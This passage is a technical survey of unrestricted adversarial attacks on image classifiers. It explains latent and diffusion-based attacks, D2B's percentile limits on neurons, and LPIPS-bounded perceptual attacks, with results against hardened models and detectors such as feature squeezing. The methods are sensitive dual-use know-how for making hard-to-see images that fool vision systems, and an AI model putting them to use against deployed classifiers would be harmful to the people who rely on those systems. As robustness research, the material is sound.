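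In this formula, $x_0$ is the decoder's reconstruction of the photograph, $D_2(D_1(z_0))$, not the photograph itself, so the distance doesn't include the decoder's reconstruction error. Čermák and Adam acknowledge a related drawback, that the method can attack only images the decoder can represent. They also chose their ImageNet animals by hand, so the examples show what the changes look like but not how reliably the method works on arbitrary photographs.

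### Diffusion models

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which create pictures by removing noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, the usual choice, removes noise from a compressed version of the picture called a latent. An autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together, converts between pixels and latents. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces the standard method to DiffAttack. The attacker runs the denoising backwards to find a noisy latent that regenerates a given photograph, then changes that latent to raise a classifier's loss on the regenerated picture.

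Computing the gradient normally means storing every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making the steps reversible. It keeps two copies of the latent and updates each using the other, so it can recover any earlier state exactly instead of storing it. Peak memory fell from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

Their attack takes the latent 20 steps into a 50-step noising process and splits it with a Haar wavelet into coarse and fine parts. It changes only the coarse part, denoises and decodes the result, and repeats this for 20 rounds. There is no pixel cap. A penalty on LPIPS holds the picture near the original. With a ResNet-50 as the source, the results on ten other models were:

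| Attack | Type | Success | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | Pixel | 40.5% | 0.143 | 85.3 |
| PI-FGSM | Pixel | 48.7% | 0.136 | 97.9 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 60.5% | 0.378 | 76.6 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 60.9% | 0.137 | 62.6 |
| IDATA | Diffusion | 62.7% | 0.133 | 59.8 |

The models misclassified 10.6% of the clean images, so part of each attack's success rate is ordinary error. IDATA transfers much better than the pixel attacks but has only a tiny advantage in LPIPS, even though, unlike them, it minimises LPIPS directly. The gap is wider in FID, which scores whole sets of images. Pan and colleagues also show that earlier diffusion attacks tend to sharpen pictures unnaturally, most clearly in an image of a steamed bun.

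Hardened models remain vulnerable to this kind of change. IDATA attacks built on a different source model fooled four of them 62.8% of the time on average, compared with 29.5% for DI-FGSM.

Attackers can also search latents without gradients. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six trial-and-error attacks from pixels to diffusion latents. On a ResNet-50, its attack beat an earlier latent method with ten times as many queries.

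An attack can also skip the denoising steps. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) changes the latent of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and decodes it. Attacks crafted on a ResNet-50 succeeded 89.9% of the time on average across nine models, including the ResNet-50 itself, compared with 83.4% for the best competing method.

They also ran a decoder-only control, in which they encoded and decoded the photographs without an attack. The error rate was only 10.2%, but PSNR was 25.98 decibels, a typical change of about 13 levels per value, and LPIPS was 0.118. IDATA uses a different version of Stable Diffusion and a different image size, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But if its autoencoder loses a similar amount, much of its LPIPS of 0.133 comes from reconstruction, and improving the attack would not reduce that part.

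The same loss undermines the attack's pixel budget. Shaar and colleagues penalize any pixel change above 16 levels, but their finished images have a PSNR of 22.26 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels. The success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% for budgets from 4 to 32 levels. Even reconstructing an image without attacking it typically changes pixel values by 13 levels, so the lower budgets could not be met.

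In a small test, eight people judged, one image at a time, whether each was original or modified. They called 91.5% of clean photographs original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images and 19.0% of the latent attack's. For two pixel attacks, the figures were 19.2% and 11.5%. Working in latents can clearly help modified images look natural, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

These attacks are also slow. On a V100 processor, the latent attack took 38 seconds per image and DiffAttack took 68, while the fastest pixel attack took about half a second.

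### Changes across the whole picture

A channel's mean and standard deviation are computed over all its positions, so changing them can alter the channel everywhere. Suppose a channel responds to fur and is active at only one of four positions, with values (0, 0, 0, 8). Raising the standard deviation by a factor of 1.5 while keeping the mean at 2 gives (−1, −1, −1, 11). The three positions without fur are now negative, which this layer can never produce because it ends in a ReLU. No real image has those features, so the decoder can only produce an image with similar ones.

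The attacker can keep a channel's zeros at zero by scaling its mean and standard deviation by the same factor. Even then, the change affects every place where the channel is active, so the attack cannot alter the fur on a dog's back without also altering the fur around its eyes. The problem is worse with generator codes, where one number may change pose, lighting and background together.

A consistent colour shift across the whole picture can pass for different lighting, which is probably why such large style changes can look natural. But the same shift can look unnatural in some areas, such as a smooth sky or a familiar face.

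Stable Diffusion's latents are a partial exception. They form a grid in which each cell mainly describes one small block of the picture, and Shaar and colleagues found their changes concentrated on the main object. But the autoencoder still redraws the whole picture, including parts the attack doesn't need to change. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) also reports that latents are sensitive to small amounts of noise and that fooling the classifier conflicts with keeping the picture consistent. Its method fine-tunes the diffusion model for visual consistency before running the attack.

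Reconstruction error, at least, is avoidable. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *RIA* (2022), used a reversible network in place of a separate encoder and decoder. It splits its values into two halves, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, and computes

$$y = x + F(\tilde{x}), \qquad \tilde{y} = \tilde{x} + G(y)$$

Subtracting $G(y)$ from $\tilde{y}$ recovers $\tilde{x}$, and subtracting $F(\tilde{x})$ from $y$ then recovers $x$. If the features are unchanged, this inversion reproduces the original photograph exactly. IDATA uses a similar method for its denoising steps, but not for the autoencoder around them, which loses information.

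RIA keeps a pixel cap of 8/255. In a 2022 test on ImageNet, it fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.95% of images with an SSIM of 0.972, while PGD fooled it on all of them with an SSIM of 0.897. RIA also stops at its first success, which would keep changes small with any method, so the reversible network may not be the only reason for the higher SSIM.

However, exact inversion does not confine a change to one part of the image. To do that, an attack has to limit changes at individual positions within a channel. In D2B, Xu and colleagues set a bound on each neuron so that changes stay on local features already in the picture.

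## How can each neuron be given its own limit?

Each value that a filter computes at one position in the picture counts as a separate neuron. An earlier attack used a single limit for all the neurons in a layer. D2B (Deep Distribution Bounded Attack) instead bases each neuron's limit on how its activation varies across ordinary photographs. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2022) chose this design in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* after a simpler design produced noisy images.

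### One limit for a whole layer

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, split a classifier at a hidden layer. The early part, $h$, turns the image into activations, and the late part, $g$, turns those activations into class scores. They gave each layer an L-infinity limit proportional to the average of

$$\|h(x') - h(x)\|_\infty$$

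over the test images, where $x'$ is an ordinary adversarial version of $x$. They then ran PGD on the activations themselves, within that limit. Hardened models were more fragile at their hidden layers than at their input.

Their Latent Attack exploits this weakness by alternating between two steps. It first changes the activations, within the layer's limit, to make $g$ misclassify. It then changes the pixels, within a pixel cap, so that $h$ produces activations as close as possible to the altered ones.

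In 2019, the Latent Attack was about as effective as PGD. A hardened model that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes was 47.46% accurate under the Latent Attack and 47.41% accurate under ten steps of PGD. With a hundred classes, the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%. The largest gap was on handwritten digits, where accuracy fell to 90.78% under the Latent Attack and 92.52% under 100 steps of PGD.

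The weak layers were more useful for defence. Kumari and colleagues briefly retrained hardened models on altered activations as well as altered images. After two passes through the ten-class photographs, accuracy under PGD was 53.84%, compared with 47.12% after the same amount of ordinary adversarial training. Adding random noise to the activations instead gave 46.99%, so the gain depended on choosing harmful changes. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the method raised accuracy under attack from 17.52% to 22.00% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points.

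A single limit per layer was not meant to control appearance here, and it is too crude to do so. With a limit of 0.5, a neuron whose activation stays between 0 and 1 can change by half its range, while one that varies between 0 and 100 can change by only 0.5% of its range.

### A fixed share of each neuron's range

Xu and colleagues first tried scaling the limit to each neuron. They recorded every neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training images and allowed its activation to change by up to a fixed percentage of that range. For example, if a neuron ranges from 0 to 1,000 and has a value of 500 for the image being attacked, a 10% allowance lets it vary between 400 and 600. They enforced the limits as BIM does, by clipping any value that went outside them.

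The images looked unnatural. In one example, an attack on a hardened ResNet152 with an allowance of only 2% produced a visibly noisier image than D2B did. It was also less effective, with a confidence score of 46.4 compared with D2B's 77.6.

Setting a neuron's limit as a percentage of its recorded range can treat very different changes as equal. Suppose a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its recorded extremes are −5 and 5. A limit of 10% of that range allows a change of 1. Moving from 0 to 1 passes the activations for 34% of all photographs, while moving from 3 to 4 passes those for about 0.13%. Xu and colleagues argue that the first move is a much larger change in whatever the neuron detects. The range also depends on two extremes, each from a single photograph, so one odd picture can loosen the limit for every other.

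They contrast this with pixels, where they assume a fixed range corresponds to a fixed change in what people perceive. The experiment by Sen and colleagues shows that it doesn't, so the two spaces differ less than this argument suggests.

Clipping causes a separate problem because clipping an activation, unlike clipping a pixel, doesn't change the picture. It only stops that neuron from influencing the next pixel change, while other neurons that depend on the same pixels can still change them. In the strip of four grey pixels, the edge filter's first output depends on pixels 1 and 2, and its second on pixels 2 and 3. Clipping the first output doesn't stop the second from changing pixel 2, which moves the first output further past its limit.

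### Limits by percentile

D2B measures a change by how many photographs the neuron passes on the way. Let $C_i(y)$ be the share of training images on which neuron $i$ has an activation of at most $y$. This is the neuron's cumulative distribution function, and its inverse $C_i^{-1}$ turns a share back into an activation. If the neuron has the value $y_i$ on the original image, its value $y_i'$ on the altered image must satisfy

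$$C_i^{-1}\big(\max(C_i(y_i)-\epsilon,\,0)\big)\;\le\; y_i' \;\le\; C_i^{-1}\big(\min(C_i(y_i)+\epsilon,\,1)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the allowance, measured as a share of images instead of a number of pixel levels. The maximum and minimum just keep the shares between 0 and 1. The resulting range runs from $\text{low}_i$ to $\text{high}_i$.

For a standard normal neuron and an allowance of 0.10, the formula gives these ranges:

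| Original activation | Share of images at or below it | Lowest allowed | Highest allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.65 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 1.16 | Largest value observed |

At 0, the neuron may move by a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. At 2, adding 10 percentage points would exceed 100%, so the upper limit is the largest activation in the training data. In a sample of a million normal values, that would be about 4.9, so the neuron could rise by nearly three standard deviations, more than eleven times as far as it could from 0.

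With this allowance, an activation above 1.28 has no upper limit, and one below −1.28 has no lower limit. Each case covers a tenth of all images, so a neuron lacks one of its limits on a fifth of them. For any continuous distribution and any allowance $\epsilon$ below one half, this share is $2\epsilon$.

Xu and colleagues justify loose limits in the tails by arguing that a model is probably insensitive to changes in an activation that is already very large, but they did not test this separately. The loose tails probably also help to hide the noise through masking, in which existing texture makes added noise harder to see. In a clear sky, an edge-detecting neuron is near the middle of its distribution, where the limit is tight, so even faint grain would reach the limit. In fur or gravel, the same filter produces activations far from the middle, where the limit is loose, so the attack can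 add more noise.

An experiment with an allowance of only 0.0005% of images fits this explanation. Xu and colleagues magnified D2B's pixel changes two million times and compared them with equally small changes from BIM. D2B's changes followed the shapes and textures in the picture, while BIM's were spread more evenly.

Still, an unusual activation does not guarantee that a change to the picture will be hard to see. A neuron that responds to pure white may have an extreme activation on a snowfield, where there is no texture to hide a change. The edge detectors would still have tight limits there, so the method depends on limiting many kinds of neuron at once.

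### Choosing where to measure

A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and then applies a ReLU. Xu and colleagues call the results of one such operation, across all filters and positions, a plane. A plane on which they place limits is a "throttle plane". They look for one that lies before the ReLU, has roughly normally distributed activations, and forms a complete cut through the network, meaning that every path from input to output crosses it.

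The strip shows why it matters whether a limit is placed before or after the ReLU. Raising the strip's last pixel from 50 to 200 changes the edge filter's third output from −150 to 0, but the ReLU gives 0 either way. The change of 150 would therefore count toward a limit placed before the ReLU but not toward one placed after it.

Xu and colleagues prefer normally distributed activations because of their high entropy, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable a neuron's values are. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same mean and variance. They take high entropy to mean that a neuron carries more information and so gives finer control over the picture. The percentile formula also works for other distributions, as long as they have no large lumps. A ReLU creates a lump at 0 by turning every negative value into 0.

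The complete cut matters in residual networks such as ResNet, where each block splits into two routes. The main path runs through convolutions, while the shortcut skips them. The block then adds the two results and applies a ReLU. Xu and colleagues tried limits at four places in one block of a hardened ResNet152, using the same allowance and a photograph of a dog:

| Position of the limit | Average entropy | Complete cut? | Resulting image |
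|---|---|---|---|
| After the final ReLU | 4.0 | Yes | Less natural |
| On the sum, before the ReLU | 5.1 | Yes | Most natural |
| On the main path only | 5.8 | No | Unnatural |
| On the main path and the shortcut separately | 4.5 | Yes | Less natural |

The main path has the highest entropy, but limiting it alone fails because the attack can send its changes through the shortcut. Limiting both routes separately prevents this but allows too much change when they move together. Suppose both routes carry independent standard normal values at 0, with an allowance of 0.10. Each may rise by 0.25, so their sum can rise by 0.50. The same allowance applied directly to the sum, which has a standard deviation of 1.41, would let it rise by only 0.36.

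One photograph is not enough to show which position is best in general. But the failures after the ReLU and on the main path result from how the network is built, so they should also appear with other images.

Xu and colleagues limit three planes at once to control both fine texture and broader outlines. In VGG16, the network they used for their main visual tests, the planes follow the second, fourth and seventh of thirteen convolutional layers. All three are in roughly the first half of the network, where features are mostly edges, textures and simple patterns, so D2B limits local detail more directly than whole objects. When the limits were loose, some images contained a repeating pattern, and Xu and colleagues suspected that limiting deeper planes would reduce it.

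### A penalty that rises near the limit

The attack can change only pixels, so it needs some way to keep millions of activations within their ranges. D2B adds a penalty for each neuron:

$$L_i(y_i') = k\left[\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i'-y_i)}{\text{high}_i-y_i}+\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i-y_i')}{y_i-\text{low}_i}\right]^b$$

with $k = 100{,}000$ and $b = 200$. The ReLUs ensure that only one fraction is active at a time: the first if the activation has risen, the second if it has fallen. The bracket therefore contains the share of the neuron's allowance that the attack has used in that direction. For the neuron at 1 in the earlier example, rising to 1.5 uses 88% of the room above it, while falling to 0.5 overshoots the lower limit by about 40%.

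Raising this share to the 200th power makes the penalty almost zero until the activation is close to its limit:

| Share of allowance used | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00007 |
| 95% | 3.5 |
| 99% | 13,400 |
| 100% | 100,000 |
| 101% | 732,000 |

For comparison, the cross-entropy loss is about 2.3 when the correct label has a probability of 0.1. The penalty hardly affects the attack at 90% of the limit, but outweighs everything else at 99%. D2B moves pixels by the sign of the gradient of the combined loss, so the penalty's effect depends on its slope. Measured per full allowance, the slope rises from 0.016 at 90% to about 2.7 million at 99%. Somewhere between those points, the penalty outweighs the gain from fooling the classifier, and the pixels that were pushing the neuron toward its limit reverse direction.

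Xu and colleagues considered the logarithmic penalty that is standard in this kind of optimisation. It becomes infinite at the limit and is undefined beyond it. A pixel change can switch on a previously inactive neuron and push other activations straight past their limits, and the calculation then fails. A penalty that is zero inside the range and large outside it avoids that failure, but it stays at zero even as an activation approaches its limit.

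They also tested a linear penalty with a multiplier of a million, which began at 95% of the allowance. It converged more slowly than the polynomial penalty and kept fewer images within their limits.

In standard single-precision arithmetic, the polynomial penalty still becomes too large to store once an activation exceeds its allowance by about 47%. After a numerical error, the attack restores the last image that met the limits, reduces the step size and continues.

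### A separate network for the limits

D2B can take its limits from the target model, but Xu and colleagues got the best results by taking them from a separate reference model, because a target may have no suitable throttle plane. The altered image goes through both networks. The target supplies the classification loss, the reference model supplies the penalties, and both send gradients back to the same pixels.

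With a separate reference model, the attack can also change the target's features a lot while barely changing the reference model's, provided that the two networks respond to noise differently.

In untargeted attacks on a ResNet50, using VGG16 as the reference model for the limits produced more natural images, while using the hardened ResNet152 allowed stronger attacks. Xu and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because VGG16's activations were closer to normal distributions. In both reference models, neurons near the image border fitted a normal distribution less well because convolutional layers pad the edges with zeros.

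A 224 × 224 photograph needs about 5.6 million limits, one for each neuron in the three VGG16 planes, or 37 for every pixel value. Each neuron needs its own distribution, computed from the training images. Storing just 100 percentiles per neuron would take more than 560 million numbers, although this preparation happens only once for each reference model.

The attack also needs an allowance for each plane. To set these allowances, Xu and colleagues ran BIM with pixel changes capped at 4% of the pixel range, about 10 levels. For each image, they found the neuron on each plane whose value moved past those of the largest share of photographs, then averaged that share over the images. For a ResNet50, the averages were 0.62, 0.83 and 0.90 on the three planes. Even a cap of 10 levels therefore typically moves at least one neuron's value on the third plane across most of its distribution. "D2B10"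 means an allowance of 10% of these averages, "D2B20" means 20%, and so on.

The percentages look small, but on the third plane they lead to quite loose limits. The last two columns below follow from the formula:

| Setting | Allowance, first plane | Allowance, third plane | Range for a standard normal neuron at 0, third plane | Third-plane activations with one side open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2B10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | ±0.23 | 18% |
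| D2B20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | ±0.47 | 36% |
| D2B30 | 0.19 | 0.27 | ±0.74 | 54% |
| D2B40 | 0.25 | 0.36 | ±1.08 | 72% |
| D2B50 | 0.31 | 0.45 | ±1.64 | 90% |

In the heavier settings, most neurons on the third plane can move all the way to their recorded extreme in at least one direction. The percentile distances that Xu and colleagues report don't measure how much these neurons' activations change. If a neuron's activation starts above its value on 97.7% of images, it can rise by at most 2.3 percentile points, whether the activation increases slightly or doubles. The first plane has tighter limits, which may largely explain why these images stay close to the originals.

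### Running the attack

Once the distributions and allowances are ready, the attack on one photograph goes as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the reference model and look up the range for every neuron on the throttle planes.
2. Search for a suitable step size.
3. Run the current image through both networks and add the penalties to the classification loss.
4. Move each pixel by one step, using the sign of the combined gradient.
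5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack's confidence stops increasing.

Step 2 has to search for a step size because a small pixel change can push a neuron's activation past its values on a large share of photographs. If the step is too large, the image jumps back and forth across its limits. No single step size suits every model and plane, so Xu and colleagues use a binary search. They start with the interval from 0 to 255 levels and run a short trial at its midpoint, 127.5. If the trial breaks the limits, they keep the lower half of the interval. Otherwise, they keep the upper half. Ten trials narrow the interval to a quarter of a level. These trials add to the computation needed to run two networks at every step.

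### Does the penalty keep activations within their limits?

Xu and colleagues compared the penalty with clipping and with a two-step method like that of Kumari and colleagues. They attacked a hardened ResNet152 and allowed each neuron 1% of its recorded range. They used ranges here, instead of percentiles, to make the methods comparable. The overshoot column gives the largest share of its allowance that any neuron used, averaged over the images, so a figure above 100% means a broken limit:

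| Method | Images within all limits | Largest share of allowance used | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial penalty | 97% | 91% | 25.8% |
| Two-step optimisation | 0% | 204% | 21.9% |
| Clipping | 0% | 429% | 21.9% |

The penalty kept almost every image within its limits, while the other methods kept none. Xu and colleagues describe the overshoot as an order of magnitude smaller, but in these figures it is two to five times smaller. The comparison is much stronger evidence about enforcing limits than about fooling the model, because the success rates are close and there is no error rate for unaltered photographs.

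The two-step method fails because it chooses activations before checking whether any image can produce them. Suppose a layer computes three differences from the first three pixels of the strip: the second minus the first, the third minus the second, and the third minus the first. For pixel values (100, 150, 200), the differences are 50, 50 and 100. The third difference always equals the sum of the other two. The first step, which works on the activations alone, might choose 55, 55 and 95, which no image can produce. The closest possible values by squared error are the original 50, 50 and 100, so fitting the pixels undoes the whole change.

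Because the network has many more neurons than the image has pixels, such dependencies are widespread. D2B avoids the problem by changing the pixels directly, so every activation it measures comes from an actual image.

### Do percentiles work better than ranges?

The first design combined two weaknesses, the ranges and the clipping, so its noisy images don't show how much damage each caused. Another test separates them. Xu and colleagues attacked the hardened ResNet152 with VGG16 as the reference model and used the polynomial penalty for both kinds of limit, so only the limits differed.

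Percentile limits gave better SSIM scores than range limits throughout. People also preferred the images made with percentile limits at allowances above 20% of BIM's average change. At smaller allowances they slightly preferred the images made with range limits, which Xu and colleagues attribute to chance. These results support percentile limits for stronger attacks, where the limits matter most, but leave open whether they are better for very small changes.

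### Smoothing neighbouring changes

Even with every neuron inside its limit, the altered images sometimes had a visible checkerboard pattern, mainly when VGG16 was the reference model. Xu and colleagues suspected that this happened because the limits apply to each neuron separately and don't account for how neighbouring neurons normally vary together. Many small changes can add up to a pattern that people notice immediately.

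They therefore added a smoothing term. For each neuron, let $q$ be the share of photographs it has passed, divided by the allowance, and let $\bar q$ be the average of $q$ over the surrounding 3 × 3 block in the same channel. The term is

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum (\bar q - q)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons on the plane. If one neuron uses 90% of its allowance and its eight neighbours use none, the average is 0.1 and that neuron contributes $0.8^2 = 0.64$ to the sum. If all nine use 90%, it contributes nothing.

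In the published formula, $q$ is an absolute value, so it ignores whether a neuron rises or falls. The term therefore adds no penalty when one neuron rises and its neighbor falls by the same share, although alternating rises and falls also form a checkerboard. In practice, the term still removed most of the pattern.

Its effect was large in tests on the hardened ResNet152. The tests measured the human preference rate, which is how often people judge the altered image to be the real one of a pair. A rate of 50% means they cannot tell the two apart.

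| Setting | Smoothing | Human preference rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2B10 | No | 13% | 62% |
| D2B10 | Yes | 50% | 67% |
| D2B50 | No | 14% | 100% |
| D2B50 | Yes | 20% | 100% |

Without smoothing, people identified the altered image in 87% of pairs even at the tightest setting, and loosening the limits fivefold made no difference. They recognized the altered images by the checkerboard pattern. Limits on individual VGG16 neurons are therefore not enough to hide an attack. With smoothing, the size of the limits affected how often people identified the altered image, and at the tightest setting they did no better than guessing.

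Smoothing also raised the success rate slightly at D2B10, which is unusual for an extra restriction. Xu and colleagues suggest that smoothing makes the optimisation easier. The hardened ResNet152 produced no checkerboard when used as the reference model, so they ran this comparison only with VGG16.

### Detectors and newer models

Feature squeezing simplifies an image to expose adversarial noise. Against the hardened ResNet152, D2B40 still succeeded on 79 to 99 of 100 images after three versions of feature squeezing, and on 64 after JPEG compression. No rival attack succeeded on more than 60 in any of these tests. On a third detector, D2B40 did about as well as most rivals, succeeding on 46 of 70 images. Xu and colleagues had not adapted any of the attacks to the detectors, and the detectors' designers had not built them with D2B in mind.

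Xu and colleagues tested D2B on convolutional classifiers (ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and VGG). No one appears to have published a test of it on a vision transformer or on any model from 2025 or 2026.

The percentile formula would work unchanged in a vision transformer, but the throttle plane would have to be chosen carefully. Each block of a standard vision transformer adds its output to a running total that also bypasses the block. Limiting only a block's output would leave the bypass unlimited, as limiting only the main path does in a ResNet, so the limits would have to apply to the running total.

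Allowances would probably also have to differ with depth. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that adversarial changes in vision transformers start small in the early layers and grow in later ones. BIM's effect also grows with depth across the three throttle planes, from 0.62 to 0.90. D2B already adjusts for this by setting each plane's allowance separately.

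## Can one learned distance serve as the limit?

D2B sets a separate limit for every neuron it measures. A learned distance combines these measurements into a single number, so the attacker sets only one limit, as with pixel changes. The usual choice is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Attacks limited by LPIPS are very effective against classifiers. However, LPIPS is itself computed with a neural network, and small changes to an image can fool that network too.

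### How LPIPS works

LPIPS compares two images in four steps:

1. Run both images through a network trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet or VGG, and record the features at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, treat the values of all the channels as one vector and divide it by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's vectors from the other's and multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight.
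4. Square the lengths of these differences, average them over the positions in each layer, and add up the layers.

Written out, with $\hat\phi^{\,l}_{ij}$ for the normalised vector at row $i$ and column $j$ of layer $l$, $\omega_l$ for the weights, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ for the layer's height and width:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\|\,\omega_l \odot \big(\hat\phi^{\,l}_{ij}(x)-\hat\phi^{\,l}_{ij}(x')\big)\big\|_2^2$$

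In a layer with two channels and one position, the original image might give (3, 4) and the altered image (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so dividing by length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the difference is (0.2, −0.2). Multiplying by channel weights of 1 and 0.5 gives (0.2, −0.1), which has a squared length of 0.05. If the layer had three more positions where nothing changed, the average over all four would be 0.0125.

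The weights come from human judgments about which of two distorted versions of an image patch was closer to the original. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) reports that the VGG version of LPIPS scores 68.65% at predicting these judgments, compared with about 63% for L2 distance and SSIM. People score only 73.9%, because they often disagree. LPIPS is therefore clearly better than the older measures at ranking distortions, but a limit also requires knowing the distance at which a change becomes visible, and these rankings don't establish that.

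An attack can strengthen or weaken all the channels at a position by the same factor without adding to the distance measured in that layer. For example, doubling both channels from (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the normalised vector at (0.6, 0.8), so the measured change is zero.

LPIPS also pools its budget over the whole picture. Suppose an attack has a budget of 0.25 over five equally weighted layers, or 0.05 per layer. It could turn every feature vector by about 13 degrees, or it could turn the vectors at only 2.5% of positions by 90 degrees, the most possible when no feature is negative. On a 224 × 224 photograph, 2.5% of the area is a square of about 35 × 35 pixels, though the real patch would have to be smaller because deeper layers respond to overlapping areas. D2B's separate limits for each neuron would restrict such a concentrated change much more tightly.

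### Perceptual PGD

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS as a hard limit. They left out the learned weights and took the square root of the sum, so their distance is the ordinary L2 distance between two long lists of normalised features. Their limit of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 before the square root, and isn't comparable with the LPIPS scores in other papers.

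Their first attack, Perceptual PGD, follows the pattern of PGD: take a step that raises the loss, then return to the allowed set. Both parts are harder than with pixels. Under an L-infinity limit, the best step is the sign of the gradient. Here the best step is the pixel change that raises the loss most for a given change in the features. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which each feature responds to each pixel, $g$ the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ the step size measured in features. For small steps, the problem and its solution are

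$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \|J\delta\|_2\le\eta, \qquad \delta^* \propto (J^\top J)^{-1}g$$

The attack raises the loss more for the same change in features by moving pixels further where the measuring network responds less. Suppose moving pixel A by one level changes the features by 2, and moving pixel B by one level changes them by 1 in a perpendicular direction. Both raise the loss by 1 per level. The formula then moves A by 0.25 and B by 1, which raises the loss by 1.25 and changes the features by about 1.12. Moving both pixels by 0.5 would change the features by the same amount but raise the loss by only 1.

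For a 224 × 224 photograph, $J^\top J$ has about 22.7 billion entries, which makes it far too large to invert. Laidlaw and colleagues instead approximate the solution with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying the matrix by one vector at a time.

After the step, the image may be outside the limit. They tried two ways of projecting it back:

- **Bisection** searches the straight line between the original and the altered image. If the midpoint is outside the limit, the search continues in the half nearer the original, and otherwise in the other half. Ten halvings locate the limit to about a thousandth of the line's length.
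- **Newton's method** follows the gradient of the distance until the image is inside the limit, usually in two or three steps. It doesn't have to retreat towards the original along a straight line, so it can land on a closer allowed image.

### The Lagrangian attack

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack avoids projecting at every step. It subtracts a penalty from the loss instead:

$$\max_{x'}\; L(x') - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; d(x',x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

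The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows in proportion to any excess. With a limit of 0.5, a distance of 0.6 and $\lambda = 10$, it equals 1. The attack starts with $\lambda = 0.01$ and runs a full round of steps. If the image ends up outside the limit, the attack multiplies $\lambda$ by 10 and runs another round, for five rounds in all. A final projection removes any remaining excess.

D2B's designers rejected this kind of penalty. It is easier to manage with a single distance, because one projection at the end can bring the whole image back within the limit.

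Both attacks need many more runs of the network than ordinary PGD, which takes 40 forward runs per image for 40 steps. With 40 steps and ten halvings per projection, Perceptual PGD takes 760 when the target model also measures the distance. The Lagrangian attack takes 412.

### The target's own features or another network's

In a self-bounded attack, the target model also supplies the features for the distance. In an externally bounded attack, a separate reference model does. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two on a ResNet-50 that they had hardened with perceptual attacks, using 100 ImageNet classes. They set the limit at 0.25 for the model's own features and 0.5 for AlexNet's, because AlexNet tends to give distances about twice as large. Without an attack, the model was 72.6% accurate. Under attack, its accuracy in 2020 was:

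| Attack | Features that set the limit | Bisection | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | The target's own | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Perceptual PGD | AlexNet's | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| Lagrangian | The target's own | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| Lagrangian | AlexNet's | 4.2% | 2.4% |

The externally bounded Lagrangian attack reduces the model's accuracy to nearly zero, while the self-bounded version leaves more than half of it. One likely reason is that the self-bounded version limits how much the features just before the final classification can change, so the attack can hardly change the label without reaching that limit. AlexNet's features don't have that direct link to the target's output. The model had also trained on self-bounded attacks, which probably widened the gap.

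An external limit also has the practical advantage that the same AlexNet can measure attacks on every target, whereas a self-bounded budget means something different for each model. Laidlaw and colleagues chose AlexNet because, in their study, its distances best matched how often human viewers noticed a change.

### Training on perceptual attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues also replaced the usual pixel limit in adversarial training with an LPIPS limit, and called the method perceptual adversarial training. For speed, they trained with a shorter version of the Lagrangian attack that runs one round with a rising penalty and skips the final projection.

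They then tested the models on five kinds of attack that the perceptual training had not included. Besides L-infinity and L2 noise, there was an attack on the values that JPEG compression stores, a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly, and a recolouring attack. The last column gives the share of images that withstood all five. These are accuracies from 2020 on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
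|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet's features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

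Perceptual training more than doubled the best score against all five attacks. The improvement over L2 training comes almost entirely from the spatial and recolouring attacks, which change many pixel values by large amounts without changing the picture much. L2 training did equally well or slightly better against L2 noise and the JPEG attack.

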